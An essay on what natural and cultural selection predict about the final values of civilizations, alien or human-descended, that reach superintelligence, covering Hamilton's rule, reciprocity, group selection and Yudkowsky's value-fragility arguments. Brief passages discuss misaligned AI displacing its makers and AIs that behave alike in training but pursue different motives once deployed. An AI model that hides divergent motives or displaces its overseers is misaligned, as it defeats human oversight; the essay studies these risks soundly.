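# What Natural and Cultural Selection Predict About the Values of Civilizations That Reach Superintelligence

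## What is being predicted, and by what kind of argument

Several philosophers, economists and AI researchers have tried to infer the values of distant or future civilizations from the processes that shape them. This literature uses "civilization" to mean a technological society of any origin, together with the machines that may succeed it. Any civilization that builds superintelligence (artificial intelligence far beyond human ability in nearly every field) presumably began with living things under natural selection. Its members learned from one another, so cultural evolution shaped them too, and they competed among themselves and perhaps with neighbours. If these processes favour some values over others wherever they operate, people can infer something about the values of civilizations that nobody has met. The same reasoning applies to humanity's successors.

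If Earth's civilization dies out or stays at home, another civilization may use the stars and galaxies ours could have reached. The question is what that civilization would want. Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, draws on estimates from models by Robin Hanson and Tristan Cook that expanding aliens would eventually settle our corner of the universe if humanity did not. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Riché (2025) in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we could affect, but considers the other possibility plausible enough to analyse.

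### Final values and the means to them

People want some things as means and others for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire is instrumental and would disappear without the belief. A chain of such desires has to start somewhere, or it would run in a circle or go back forever. Philosophers call the desires at the start "ultimate". Writers on AI and on civilizations more often call what an agent wants for its own sake its final values.

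Buhler points out in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) that almost any agent has some reason to gather resources and spread to new territory, because both help it achieve its goals, whatever they are. So even if we predict that advanced civilizations will expand, we can infer little about their final values. One civilization may settle galaxies to fill them with happy people and another to fill them with copies of itself, and an observer might see little difference until they had finished settling.

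Some final values are neither selfish nor kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include desires for revenge, the preservation of great art, the exploration of space and obedience to God's commandments. Even if we knew that evolution produces cooperators, or egoists, we could therefore predict only part of what a civilization would do with a galaxy.

### Fitness, behaviour and motives

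Natural selection favours traits that raise fitness, which is roughly a measure of how many descendants an organism will have. If fitness were the number of descendants an organism actually leaves, "the survival of the fittest" would mean the survival of those that survive, and fitness would explain nothing. Philosophers of biology call this the tautology problem. Pence and Ramsey trace a solution to two articles from the late 1970s, one by Robert Brandon and one by Susan Finsen and John Beatty. Both treat fitness as a propensity to leave descendants, so a healthy deer that lightning kills young still had high fitness.

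Claims about values can be circular in the same way. The statement that the values which spread furthest will be the most widespread is true in any universe. Buhler's thesis is that expansion-friendly values will be more common among the largest civilizations. He calls this trivially true and says the real uncertainty is the size of the effect. A prediction with content has to name a value in advance and explain why agents who hold it would leave more descendants, win more converts or take more territory.

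A second difficulty is that selection affects organisms' motives only through the behaviour they cause. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own fitness and raises that of others, whether or not the organism has a mind. Philosophers usually say altruism requires an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. Parental love is the standard example of the difference. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, note that selection might well give parents an ultimate desire for their children to thrive. Such parents are altruists in the philosophical sense but typically not in the biological sense, because helping their offspring raises their own fitness.

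A second parent might feed her child just as reliably as the loving parent, but only because a hungry child distresses her and she wants the distress to stop. If the two parents behave alike in every situation their ancestors met, neither leaves more descendants, so selection does not favour one motive over the other. But they would act differently if offered something new, such as a pill that removes the distress and leaves the child hungry. The second parent would have a reason to take it, and the loving parent would not. A civilization with superintelligence would constantly face such choices in conditions its ancestors never met, so even a good account of how its ancestors behaved may not reliably predict what it does next.

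AI researchers face the same problem with their own systems. Using the "behavioral selection model", they predict an AI's motives by working out which motives lead to behaviour that training reinforces. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, AIs that behave identically or very similarly in training can produce radically different outcomes once in use, depending on their motives. The model also leaves out reflection, through which an agent may change what it wants. Humans do this too, which weakens any inference from selection to the values that a long-lived civilization ends up with.

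Direct selection shapes some final values very little. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, distinguish innate desires from those an organism learns through reward and those that arise as accidental by-products. Learning by reward is very old (sea slugs do it), and in more complex animals it can produce new desires as well as new habits. The desires an animal learns this way depend on what its surroundings happened to reward, which someone reasoning from general principles about selection will not know.

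### The stages at which selection may act

Will Aldred, in a comment on Buhler's post, set out the stages in order. He starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible set of values as equally likely before any evidence. He also assumes that every agent in the universe, biological or artificial, traces back to life that arose on some planet. Natural selection then favours values that correlate with fitness. Cultural evolution, in which Aldred includes moral progress, comes next. He expects most intelligent species to have a culture, but finds it harder to say which values culture would favour. After that, civilizations face filters, which some fail to pass. Values that make self-destruction more likely, for instance through nuclear brinkmanship, tend to disappear along with the civilizations that hold them. A desire to settle space makes a civilization more likely to become space-faring,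 meaning that it uses resources far beyond its home star.

Aldred gives no formula, but for civilizations still under the control of evolved beings his scheme amounts to a product:

P(v) ∝ P₀(v) × s₁(v) × s₂(v) × s₃(v)

Here P₀ is the flat prior, v is a set of values, and the three factors give the relative success of v under natural selection, cultural evolution and the filters. Because the factors multiply, modest pressures compound, and a value that does half as well as its rival at each of the three stages ends up one eighth as common. A stage at which all values do equally well does not change the distribution of values, even if it destroys most civilizations. Asteroid strikes, for example, change the distribution only if some values make civilizations more likely to prepare for them.

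The handover from biological to artificial intelligence does not fit into the product, and Aldred calls it "a potentially important curveball". An aligned AI pursues what its makers would want on reflection; a misaligned AI pursues something else. If misaligned AI displaces its makers in some fraction m of civilizations, the overall distribution becomes a mixture:

(1 − m) × P(v among evolved beings and aligned AI) + m × P(v among misaligned AI)

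Aldred expects the values of misaligned AI to lie closer to the uniform prior, which would undo some of the earlier selection. If m were 0.9, an arbitrary figure, a perfect theory of biological and cultural evolution would describe the values of one civilization in ten. He leaves open the value of m, whether alignment failures tend to be small or large, and how many civilizations would have the sense not to build superintelligence if alignment proved impossible.

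There is some reason to doubt that misaligned values would be spread almost evenly across all possible goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that developers first train today's systems on a vast amount of human writing. The systems need human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from an early stage, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. A system can understand honesty without caring about it, but even bad goals would fall within a small part of the range of possible goals if they were built from human concepts. Natural selection has no step comparable to training on human writing.

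The uniform prior is poorly defined, because nobody has a list of all possible values to spread the probability over. If every distinct arrangement of matter counts as one possible goal, goals that involve anyone's happiness are a tiny share of the total, but that share may be large if simpler goals count for more. The choice of prior hardly matters where selection is strong, but where selection is weak, the prior mostly determines the prediction.

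The last stage is competition in space. Buhler distinguishes competition within a civilization, where the factions whose values most favor expansion come to control more, from competition between civilizations, where those most eager to expand take more territory. He thinks competition within a civilization matters far more unless value lock-in comes early, meaning that the values governing the civilization stop changing for a very long time or for good. Early lock-in would leave only the competition between civilizations. One commenter on his post doubts that either kind is strong, because this selection seems to need many different agents competing over a long period. The commenter also thinks the people now competing for control of advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansion-minded than average.

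### The typical civilization and the one that matters most

Resource weighting counts each civilization in proportion to the resources it ends up controlling. This makes it more useful than a simple average for predicting how the universe's resources will be used. If ninety-nine civilizations control one galaxy each and another controls ten thousand, the large one controls about 99% of their galaxies, even though a civilization picked at random would almost certainly be a small one.

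Counting civilizations equally and weighting them by resources can give opposite pictures. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a critical essay on Nick Bostrom's idea that the preferences of advanced civilizations might amount to norms for the rest of us, collects proposals for civilizations that stay quiet. Stanisław Lem imagined societies that merge into their surroundings. Others might hide out of fear, or leave the rest of the universe alone on principle. Such civilizations could be the great majority and still count for very little when weighted by resources. A proposal by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković is harder to classify. In it, civilizations nearly stop computing for billions of years and wait for a colder universe that makes computation more efficient, while keeping others off their territory. A civilization like this controls a lot but currently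 does very little with it. Control seems the better measure, since the civilization means to use its holdings later.

Weighting also changes which evidence is relevant. The most common kind of intelligent animal matters less than the kind whose descendants get into space early and spread widely. Riché raises the possibility that strong selection and convergent evolution (unrelated lineages arriving at similar traits) leave only a narrow range of possible ancestors for space-faring civilizations. However, Aldred's filters already include the desire to settle space, so applying that filter and then weighting the survivors by territory risks counting the same advantage twice.

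### Arguing from one planet

According to the mediocrity principle, we should treat our civilization as typical unless we have evidence that sets Earth apart. Riché applies this principle to the value a civilization produces per unit of resources. As long as we know nothing about how human ancestry affects that value, the best estimate for humanity's future civilization is the same as for space-faring civilizations in general.

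This is a weak starting point. A single observation gives some idea of an average, but estimating the spread around it takes at least two, and whether aliens would share our values depends largely on that spread. It is also unclear which population Earth is a sample of. Earth has produced a technological society but not yet a space-faring civilization, and the two groups may differ a good deal, especially after weighting by resources. Even Earth's own record is hard to interpret. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, contrasts the widening of moral concern from the tribe to other humans and partly to animals with factory farming and the genocides of the last two centuries.

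Comparing Earth's species helps a little, since a trait that evolved many times is less likely to be a fluke, but all of those species share one planet and one origin. The predictions therefore rest mainly on arguments about mechanism. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper on cooperating with agents too far away to contact, Oesterheld (2017) argues that we can get at least weak evidence about what such agents want. One way to look for it is to ask, for each value found among humans, whether selection would favour it in most intelligent species or whether it is a local accident. This method is prone to error because people can usually think up an evolutionary reason for a custom they already know exists.

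Opinions differ on how much such arguments can predict. Buhler thinks that reasoning about the values of expanding aliens is no harder than modelling their spread, which researchers already do. He also notes that there is a scientific literature on alien evolution, though it contains little about morals. *What can we say about the cosmic host* is more doubtful, likening the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, an aspiring science with nothing to experiment on. It adds that the concepts people use to think about such minds may be too human to fit them. Both views can be right if the aim is only to shift some probability between broad kinds of values, not to describe any particular civilization.

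### Five predictions and what hangs on them

The literature contains five broad views of where these processes lead.

- Evolution settles what a species must do to survive and leaves its final values to accident, so that aliens might care about almost anything.
- Selection among relatives and among groups favours cooperation in any species that reaches advanced technology, a view that *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) extends to superintelligent AIs.
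- Societies with workable norms grow, win or find imitators, and this carries civilizations towards norms that they share.
- Competition rewards whatever spreads fastest and in time wears other values away.
- Agents with almost any values can compete as hard as the situation demands and spend the proceeds on what they care about later, so that their values come through unchanged.

The views concern different stages, so a person could hold several at once. For example, selection might favor cooperation on the home planet and expansion afterwards.

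Predictions about alien values affect how much it matters to align Earth's AI. Riché argues that if other civilizations would take up most of what ours left unused, and would produce about as much value from it as ours would, then preventing human extinction loses much of its long-term importance, and the priority becomes ensuring that any civilization that spreads from Earth is aligned. If alien values are accidents that humans would find worthless, both goals keep their importance. A commenter on Buhler's case for studying alien values objected that the subject has almost no practical use, because a superintelligence descended from humanity would be better than any of us at inferring what aliens want. It probably would be, but people have to decide how much effort to put into alignment before such a superintelligence exists.

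## The view that evolution leaves a species' final values to accident

Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to a human's, but he did not expect that conscience to be the same as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

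Darwin explains why such creatures would have a conscience. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy, and an intelligent animal also remembers what it has done. An urge like hunger passes and leaves only a faint memory, but the social instincts persist, so an animal that followed the urge against them feels dissatisfied afterwards. Language then lets the community express what it wants from each member, and habit strengthens obedience. None of these steps depends on what the social instincts are, so an intelligent bee with an enduring instinct to kill her brothers would feel guilty about sparing one.

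The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would look for "a milder solution" to the problem of population. This implies that thinking beings would reason their way out of instincts like these. Darwin answered in his second edition that human societies had often turned to infanticide, which is only partly convincing, since many of them later gave it up. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe also attacked the passage. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, she rebuked Darwin for making the bees' brutality moral, but whether it counts as moral does not affect a prediction of what the bees would do.

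### Whether reflection would bring species together

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to doubt that they would. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Her argument needs the premise that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value.

Street argues that people inherit basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective pulls towards doing something, like a bird's pull to feed its chicks, rather than full judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". Language and reflection came much later and built on these tendencies. If the tendencies had been different, she argues, our considered judgements would have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the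 situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mother would not hold it against the killer. With an evolutionary history closer to that of social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and value our own survival only when it was useful to others.

A realist could reply that intelligent species would still converge, because all of them would gradually discover the same moral truths. Street thinks it is a poor scientific explanation to say that selection favoured our ancestors for their ability to grasp such truths. In her view, the feeling that one favour calls for another works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It links a circumstance to a response that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would have helped them whether or not we really ought to return favours. She also thinks reflection cannot start afresh, because we can test a value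 only against other values we hold. A species that started with different values could therefore reason without error and still end up with different values from ours.

Street favours constructivism, which makes moral facts depend on the attitudes of the beings who hold them. As Dale and Saad (2024) explain in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, this implies that a different course of evolution would have led to different attitudes and so to different moral facts, much as rules of etiquette would differ if our attitudes did. On this view, the intelligent bees would not be making a mistake that anyone could point out to them.

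Street's evidence also supports considerable overlap between species' values. She lists six judgements that people make in most times and places, including that we should promote our own survival, help our family, return good treatment and shun or punish those who harm us. She reverses each one and argues that creatures who accepted the reversed judgements would have left fewer descendants. That would presumably hold on other planets, at least for animals that live in groups and recognise one another. She calls the evolutionary claims behind her argument speculative, though she thinks the outlines are fairly secure.

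### The same behaviour from different motives

Even where selection rewards the same behaviour everywhere, it may leave the motive open, as with the loving parent and the parent who only wants relief from her own distress. In general terms, suppose an animal with motive m does b_m(c) in circumstance c. Its average fitness is then

W(m) = Σ p(c) × w(b_m(c), c)

where the sum runs over all circumstances, p(c) is how often the animal's ancestors met c, and w is the effect of the behaviour on fitness. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour wherever p(c) is above zero have the same W, whatever they would lead to elsewhere.

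For our ancestors, wanting sex and wanting children led to much the same behaviour. Contraception now lets many people satisfy the first desire without the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written more than almost anyone in defence of accidental values, uses this example in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He argues that behaviours which were only means to reproduction became things that humans want for their own sake.

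When several motives work equally well, chance largely determines which one a species gets. One mutation may have come first, or one motive may have been easier to build from what the brain already contained. In small populations, genes also spread or vanish by chance alone, which biologists call genetic drift.

But motives rarely work equally well in every respect. The distressed parent has to notice that her child is hungry, feel bad about it and believe that feeding the child will make her feel better. If any of these steps fails, the child goes hungry. Direct concern for the child needs fewer steps, so it may be more reliable, in which case selection would favour it. Such differences in reliability narrow the range of likely motives but still leave more than one.

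Selection can also strengthen a preference that began by accident. Suppose some females happen to prefer males with slightly longer tails. Their sons tend to inherit the long tails and their daughters the preference. Once enough females have the preference, long-tailed males get more mates, which spreads the genes for both the tail and the preference. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this process, known as runaway sexual selection. It can continue until longer tails harm males' survival more than they help them mate. If the females had happened to prefer a different trait at the start, selection would have strengthened that preference instead.

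### Four ways of living

The behaviour that selection favours also depends on how a species lives. The four animals below differ widely in who cares for the young, whether the same individuals interact repeatedly, and what rank brings.

| Animal | Parental care | Fairness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary octopus | The mother guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch | Adults seldom deal with the same partner twice, so a sense of fair shares would have little use | Mostly a question of which animal is larger when two meet |
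| Cod, which abandons its eggs | None, and adults sometimes eat young cod | Cod gather in shoals but have little to divide or to owe one another | Matters mainly when males compete to spawn |
| Honeybee, a eusocial insect (most members of the colony raise young that are not their own) | Workers raise the queen's offspring | Workers do not bargain, but they destroy eggs that other workers lay | A larva's diet decides whether it becomes a queen or a worker |
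| Marmoset, a cooperatively breeding primate | Fathers and older siblings carry the infants and share food with them | Helpers bear real costs, so it matters who does the work | One dominant female usually does most of the breeding and may kill a subordinate's infants |

Intelligent descendants of cod might find it strange to love one particular child. Descendants of honeybees might think it selfish to want children of their own, and descendants of octopuses might care strongly about territory but not about equal shares. These are guesses, but Darwin's examples suggest that care for the young depends more on a species' circumstances than on its complexity. He found parental affection, or something that replaces it, in starfish and spiders, and noted that earwigs have it although most of their relatives do not. He supposed that tigers feel sympathy for their own young when they suffer, but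 not for the young of other animals.

The differences in the table are less accidental than the choice between equally fit motives, because a biologist who knew how an alien species fed and bred could predict some of these differences. If most technological species turned out to live in similar ways, the differences would shrink, but uncertainty about motives would remain.

### Pebble-sorters and baby-eaters

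Yudkowsky has illustrated both kinds of accident with invented aliens. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a parable about a species whose members eat, mate and work only so that they can sort pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They have never found out what makes a heap correct, though a reader can work out that the number of pebbles has to be prime. Their war over heaps of 1,957 ends when a philosopher places a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, the prime factors of 1,957. Yudkowsky suggests that runaway sexual selection may have started the sorting.

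Agreement within a species shows only that its members started from similar values. The pebble-sorters have something much like moral progress, in that educated people come to agree about heaps their ancestors disputed. They conclude that any superintelligence would see at a glance which heaps are correct. Humans who expect aliens to share our values sometimes reason the same way, because our own societies have come to agree on more over time.

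The parable is hard to believe as biology. An animal that ate only in order to sort pebbles would probably leave fewer descendants than one that also got hungry. Runaway selection might add a passion for pebbles to a species' other desires, but would be unlikely to replace them. A more realistic pebble-sorter would also love its children and fear death, so it would have more in common with us.

The aliens in *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), are more realistic in this respect. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and each tribe kept all its young in one pen. Each parent gained by adding more of its own, but the tribe could not feed them all, and more survived if the adults ate most of them early. Tribes therefore punished any parent who hid or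 spared a child. Over time, the emotions behind this punishment also became the basis of honour and friendship, and the aliens' word for "good" literally means eating children. When technology later allowed them to have fewer young, they refused.

The story shows that a society can be loyal, scientific and internally peaceful and still horrify humans, though it is no evidence that such a species exists or is likely. The baby-eaters share many of our values, but to the human characters a single difference outweighs the rest, because the children they eat are old enough to talk and beg for their lives.

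### Are human values complex and fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes the general argument that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and from the standards by which we revise them. His premises are that human value has many parts and that losing even one of certain parts can ruin the result.

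Few people would deny that humans want many different things for their own sake. Even philosophers who think that only one of these things ultimately matters, such as happiness, would accept the premise as a description of what people want. The premise counts against aliens sharing all of our values, but it does not show how many they need to share for their future to be worth something to us.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness. This list is short, which matters because each added quality makes a species less likely to have them all. If a species had an even chance of evolving each quality, and the chances were independent, one species in eight would have all three. With a list of twenty, it would be about one in a million. The chances are probably not independent,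 since living in groups would make several such qualities more likely at once.

The second premise depends on how the parts of value combine. Let x₁, x₂ and so on measure how well a future does on each part. If the future's total worth is the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, a zero on one part loses only that part's contribution. If it is the product x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, a single zero makes the whole future worthless. Yudkowsky does not use these formulas, but his argument requires at least some parts of value to combine like the product.

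Yudkowsky's most convincing case is a civilization that makes discoveries with nobody there to experience them. Many people would say such discoveries have no value, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether a mind could make them without being conscious. His second case is a mind that has the feeling of friendship or discovery without any real friends or discoveries. People who think only experiences matter would see little wrong with this, while others would find it empty.

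His third case is boredom. Yudkowsky argues that an agent can explore as a means to its goals without enjoying novelty. He is responding to the objection that every intelligent agent has to try new things and so would eventually get bored. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. At first it does a lot of research into better methods. Each later discovery improves production by less and comes with less time left to use it, so the AI does less and less research and repeats the best method it has found. An agent with inventive rivals might have to keep exploring for much longer, but this would not make it value novelty for its own sake either. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who play the best level of the best video game forever while unconscious machines search for a better one.

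One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether the essay described human boredom in general or only Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another replied that even their lives vary more than it seems, and that real repetition would be unbearable. Either way, a loss of interest in novelty seems much less disastrous than a loss of consciousness. A civilization of contented, affectionate people with little interest in anything new would lack something important, but few of us would call it worthless.

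The examples in *Value is Fragile* also involve a single mind that pursues one goal with everything it controls. A small difference in values does the most damage in that situation. Evolved beings usually have several desires, many of which they can satisfy with modest resources, and they differ from one another, so they would be less likely to fill a galaxy with one thing unless they built a machine that did so.

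### Only some species can build technology

The best reply to this case is that most of the animals in it could never develop the technology to reach the stars. Advanced technology requires knowledge that builds up over many generations, so the young have to live alongside older members of the species and learn from them. An octopus that dies when its eggs hatch cannot teach its offspring anything. Technology also requires many individuals to divide up work and keep agreements, often with non-relatives. We should therefore expect a technological species to have a long childhood, some care for the young, curiosity and rules against cheating. On some accounts, kin and group selection would make it even more cooperative.

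The reply works well against the octopus and the cod, but less well against the honeybee. Bees already divide labour, build and store food, and they seem to lack large brains more than a suitable way of living. Eusociality also occurs in mammals such as naked mole-rats, which live in colonies with a single breeding queen. Intelligent creatures with the values of Darwin's hive-bees might well be able to build spacecraft.

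Earth's history is good evidence that high intelligence rarely evolves, but it does not show that every species that evolves it resembles us. According to a passage in *A little pessimism about Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2006), higher intelligence originated in only one of about 24 orders of mammals, some 15 to 20 million years ago, and millions of lineages never achieved it. But if a hundred very different routes to high intelligence were each as unlikely as ours, Earth's record would probably look much the same.

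The reply also predicts abilities better than final values. A technological species must be able to keep agreements, but its members might keep them because they value honesty or because they fear punishment. Several things humans care about deeply are even harder to derive from the needs of technology.

On this view, humour is one of the values that evolution leaves to accident. In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an alien who watches a Marx Brothers film and has no idea why anyone would want to. He advises readers not to pity the alien, since they have never "antled", a verb he made up for a feeling that humans lack. Laughter may help people bond or show off a quick mind, but another species could do both without it.

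A sense of beauty may be more common. Darwin thought various animals have one but admire widely different things, and those animals all share a planet and a distant ancestor with us. Aliens might love beauty as much as we do and still fill their worlds with objects that humans would find ugly or dull.

Of a civilization's values, its concern for strangers would matter most to anyone who met it. Darwin observed that social animals extend sympathy and help only to members of their own community, not to their whole species. A civilization needs trust among people who work together, but it can have that trust without caring about outsiders. Yudkowsky's baby-eaters have a strong taboo against war among themselves, but some of their fiction describes exterminating species that let their children live.

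Intelligent aliens might come to care about outsiders by reflecting on their own values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whose argument Dale and Saad mention, hold that the evolutionary origin of our values discredits egoism but not universal benevolence. If so, aliens who studied their own evolution would have a reason to stop favouring themselves. On Street's view, though, they would have to find that reason among values they already held, and a species that had never cared about outsiders might hold no values that provide one.

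## The view that kin and group selection favour cooperation in any technological species

A technological species has to cooperate, but selection does not favour cooperation just because it would benefit the species. Suppose each cooperator loses 1 unit of fitness to give 3 units to a random member of a large population, and half the population cooperates. Everyone receives 1.5 units on average, but cooperators lose 1 and are left with 0.5, while the others, called defectors, keep the full 1.5. Defectors do better in any mixture, so the cooperators die out, even though a population of only cooperators would average 2 units each and a population of only defectors would average 0.

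Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes five mechanisms that can lead natural selection to favour cooperation: kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection. All of them direct help towards cooperators more often than chance would. The mathematics does not depend on anything peculiar to Earth, so some writers expect the same mechanisms to have shaped technological species elsewhere.

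### Helping relatives

Kin selection favours traits that help relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. Selection favours an act of help if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both in terms of fitness, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share a gene through common descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more, r × b is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1. The same sacrifice for a cousin gives only 3/8, and the cousin would have to raise more than eight extra offspring to make it worthwhile. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule when he joked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins.

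How strongly selection favours helping relatives therefore depends on how a species reproduces. The cells of a human body are clones of one another, so a liver cell can pass on its genes just as well by helping the sperm or eggs as by copying itself. If intelligent aliens reproduced by cloning, Hamilton's rule would favour any sacrifice for a fellow clone that did more good than harm, but it would not favour helping a different line of clones.

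Building a spacecraft requires cooperation among more people than a family contains. According to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, kinship is an important predictor of who helps whom among humans, but people's cooperative networks extend well beyond their relatives.

### Reciprocity and reputation

Unrelated animals can gain from helping each other if they meet repeatedly. In the strategy called tit-for-tat, a player cooperates at the first meeting and afterwards copies what the other player did last time. If w is the probability that two players meet again, they have 1/(1 − w) meetings on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c every time, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player receives b once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocity pays better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

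w > c/b

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the players need more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again. This condition only ensures that reciprocators can resist defectors once reciprocity is common. With the same benefit and cost, Nowak's stricter condition requires w, the probability of meeting again, to be above 0.6. A single reciprocator among defectors is then more likely to take over the population than it would be by chance alone.

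Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental defection starts a long series of retaliations. Players do better with generous tit-for-tat, in which they forgive a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or two times in three here. If this carries over to other planets, we might expect intelligent species to have something like both resentment and forgiveness.

Direct reciprocity does not require much intelligence. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* describes reindeer that nurse one another's calves. They appear to follow both direct reciprocity and a looser rule of helping anyone once someone has helped them.

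Indirect reciprocity relies on reputation. A person helps a stranger, others hear about it, and someone else later helps the helper. This favours cooperation when q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other person's reputation. Gossip raises q, so a species with language can sustain cooperation among individuals who may never meet twice. Nowak thinks selection for this kind of cooperation was decisive in the evolution of human intelligence and also led to morality and social norms.

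Some models predict which norms will emerge. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated selection among groups with different rules for assigning reputations. The winning rule gives a good reputation to those who help the good or refuse help to the bad, and a bad reputation to those who do the opposite. If aliens had this norm, they would punish cheats promptly and forgive them once they behaved well. But they would also think badly of anyone who helped a person in disgrace, which could discourage kindness to enemies.

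Neither form of reciprocity gives anyone a reason to help those who can never return the favour and whose treatment affects nobody's reputation. Many animals are in this position with respect to humans, and a weak civilization might be in it with respect to a strong one.

Network reciprocity works without memory or gossip. If individuals interact only with their neighbours, cooperators can survive in clusters where they mostly help each other. The benefit-to-cost ratio of helping has to exceed the average number of neighbours, so a ratio of 3 is enough only if individuals have fewer than three neighbours on average. This mechanism seems more relevant to simple organisms than to members of a technological society, who deal with many others.

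### Selection among groups

Groups with many cooperators may grow faster than groups with few, even though defectors do better than cooperators within every group. Biologists use the term multilevel selection for selection that acts both among individuals within groups and among the groups themselves. For example, one group of ten might have eight cooperators and another group of ten might have two. Each member's fitness, measured as its number of offspring, is 5 plus 5 times its group's share of cooperators, minus 1 if the member cooperates.

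| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 8 | 5 | 7.4 on average |
| Offspring per defector | 9 | 6 | 6.6 on average |
| Cooperators' offspring | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| All offspring | 82 | 58 | 140 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups but rise overall from 50% to about 53%, because group A, where most of them live, produces more offspring. The geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the two effects. In the form that van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, gives, it is

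w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)

Here w is fitness, and p is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. A bar means an average over the population, and Δ means the change from parents to offspring. The covariance Cov(w, p) is positive if cooperators tend to have more offspring. The last term is the average difference in p between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness. In the example, the covariance is 0.2 and average fitness is 7. If offspring always take after their parents, the last term is zero and the share of cooperators rises by 0.2/7, or about 3 percentage points.

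The equation also works if w and p describe whole groups. Average fitness is 8.2 in group A and 5.8 in group B, each 1.2 away from the overall average of 7. Their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 away from the average of 0.5. The covariance now measures selection among the groups and is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The last term measures the cooperators' losses within the groups and is −0.16, so the sum is again 0.2.

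Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if r is the share of cooperators in the average cooperator's group minus their share in the average defector's group. Those shares are 68% and 32%, so r is 0.36. Each cooperator adds 0.5 to the fitness of all ten group members, including itself, for a total benefit of 5. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 5 is 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1. In this case, kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process.

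The result depends on how much the groups differ in their share of cooperators. If a large population formed groups of ten at random, r would be only 0.1, because a cooperator would be in a more cooperative group, on average, only by being a member of it. Then r × b would be 0.5, and cooperation would decline. Relatives staying together can keep groups different, as can cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them grow, win or attract imitators.

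Differences between groups also have to keep reappearing. If groups A and B never split or exchanged members, cooperators would keep declining in both until they disappeared. In a model that Nowak describes, groups split when they reach a certain size, and each new group replaces an old one. Cooperation can then evolve if b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With twenty groups, b/c must exceed 1.5 if the maximum size is ten and 51 if it is a thousand, so this kind of selection probably does not explain how strangers cooperate in cities.

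### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Biologists disagree about how far Hamilton's rule applies beyond simple cases. The dispute concerns inclusive fitness, which counts the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own offspring and on those of others, weighted by relatedness. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued that the concept adds nothing to ordinary natural selection theory and works only under narrow assumptions.

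Part of their case is the mathematical argument that inclusive fitness requires the effects of different acts to add together and each act to involve only two individuals. If it takes two animals to drive off a predator, the benefit of helping depends on whether another animal helps too, so no single number b describes it.

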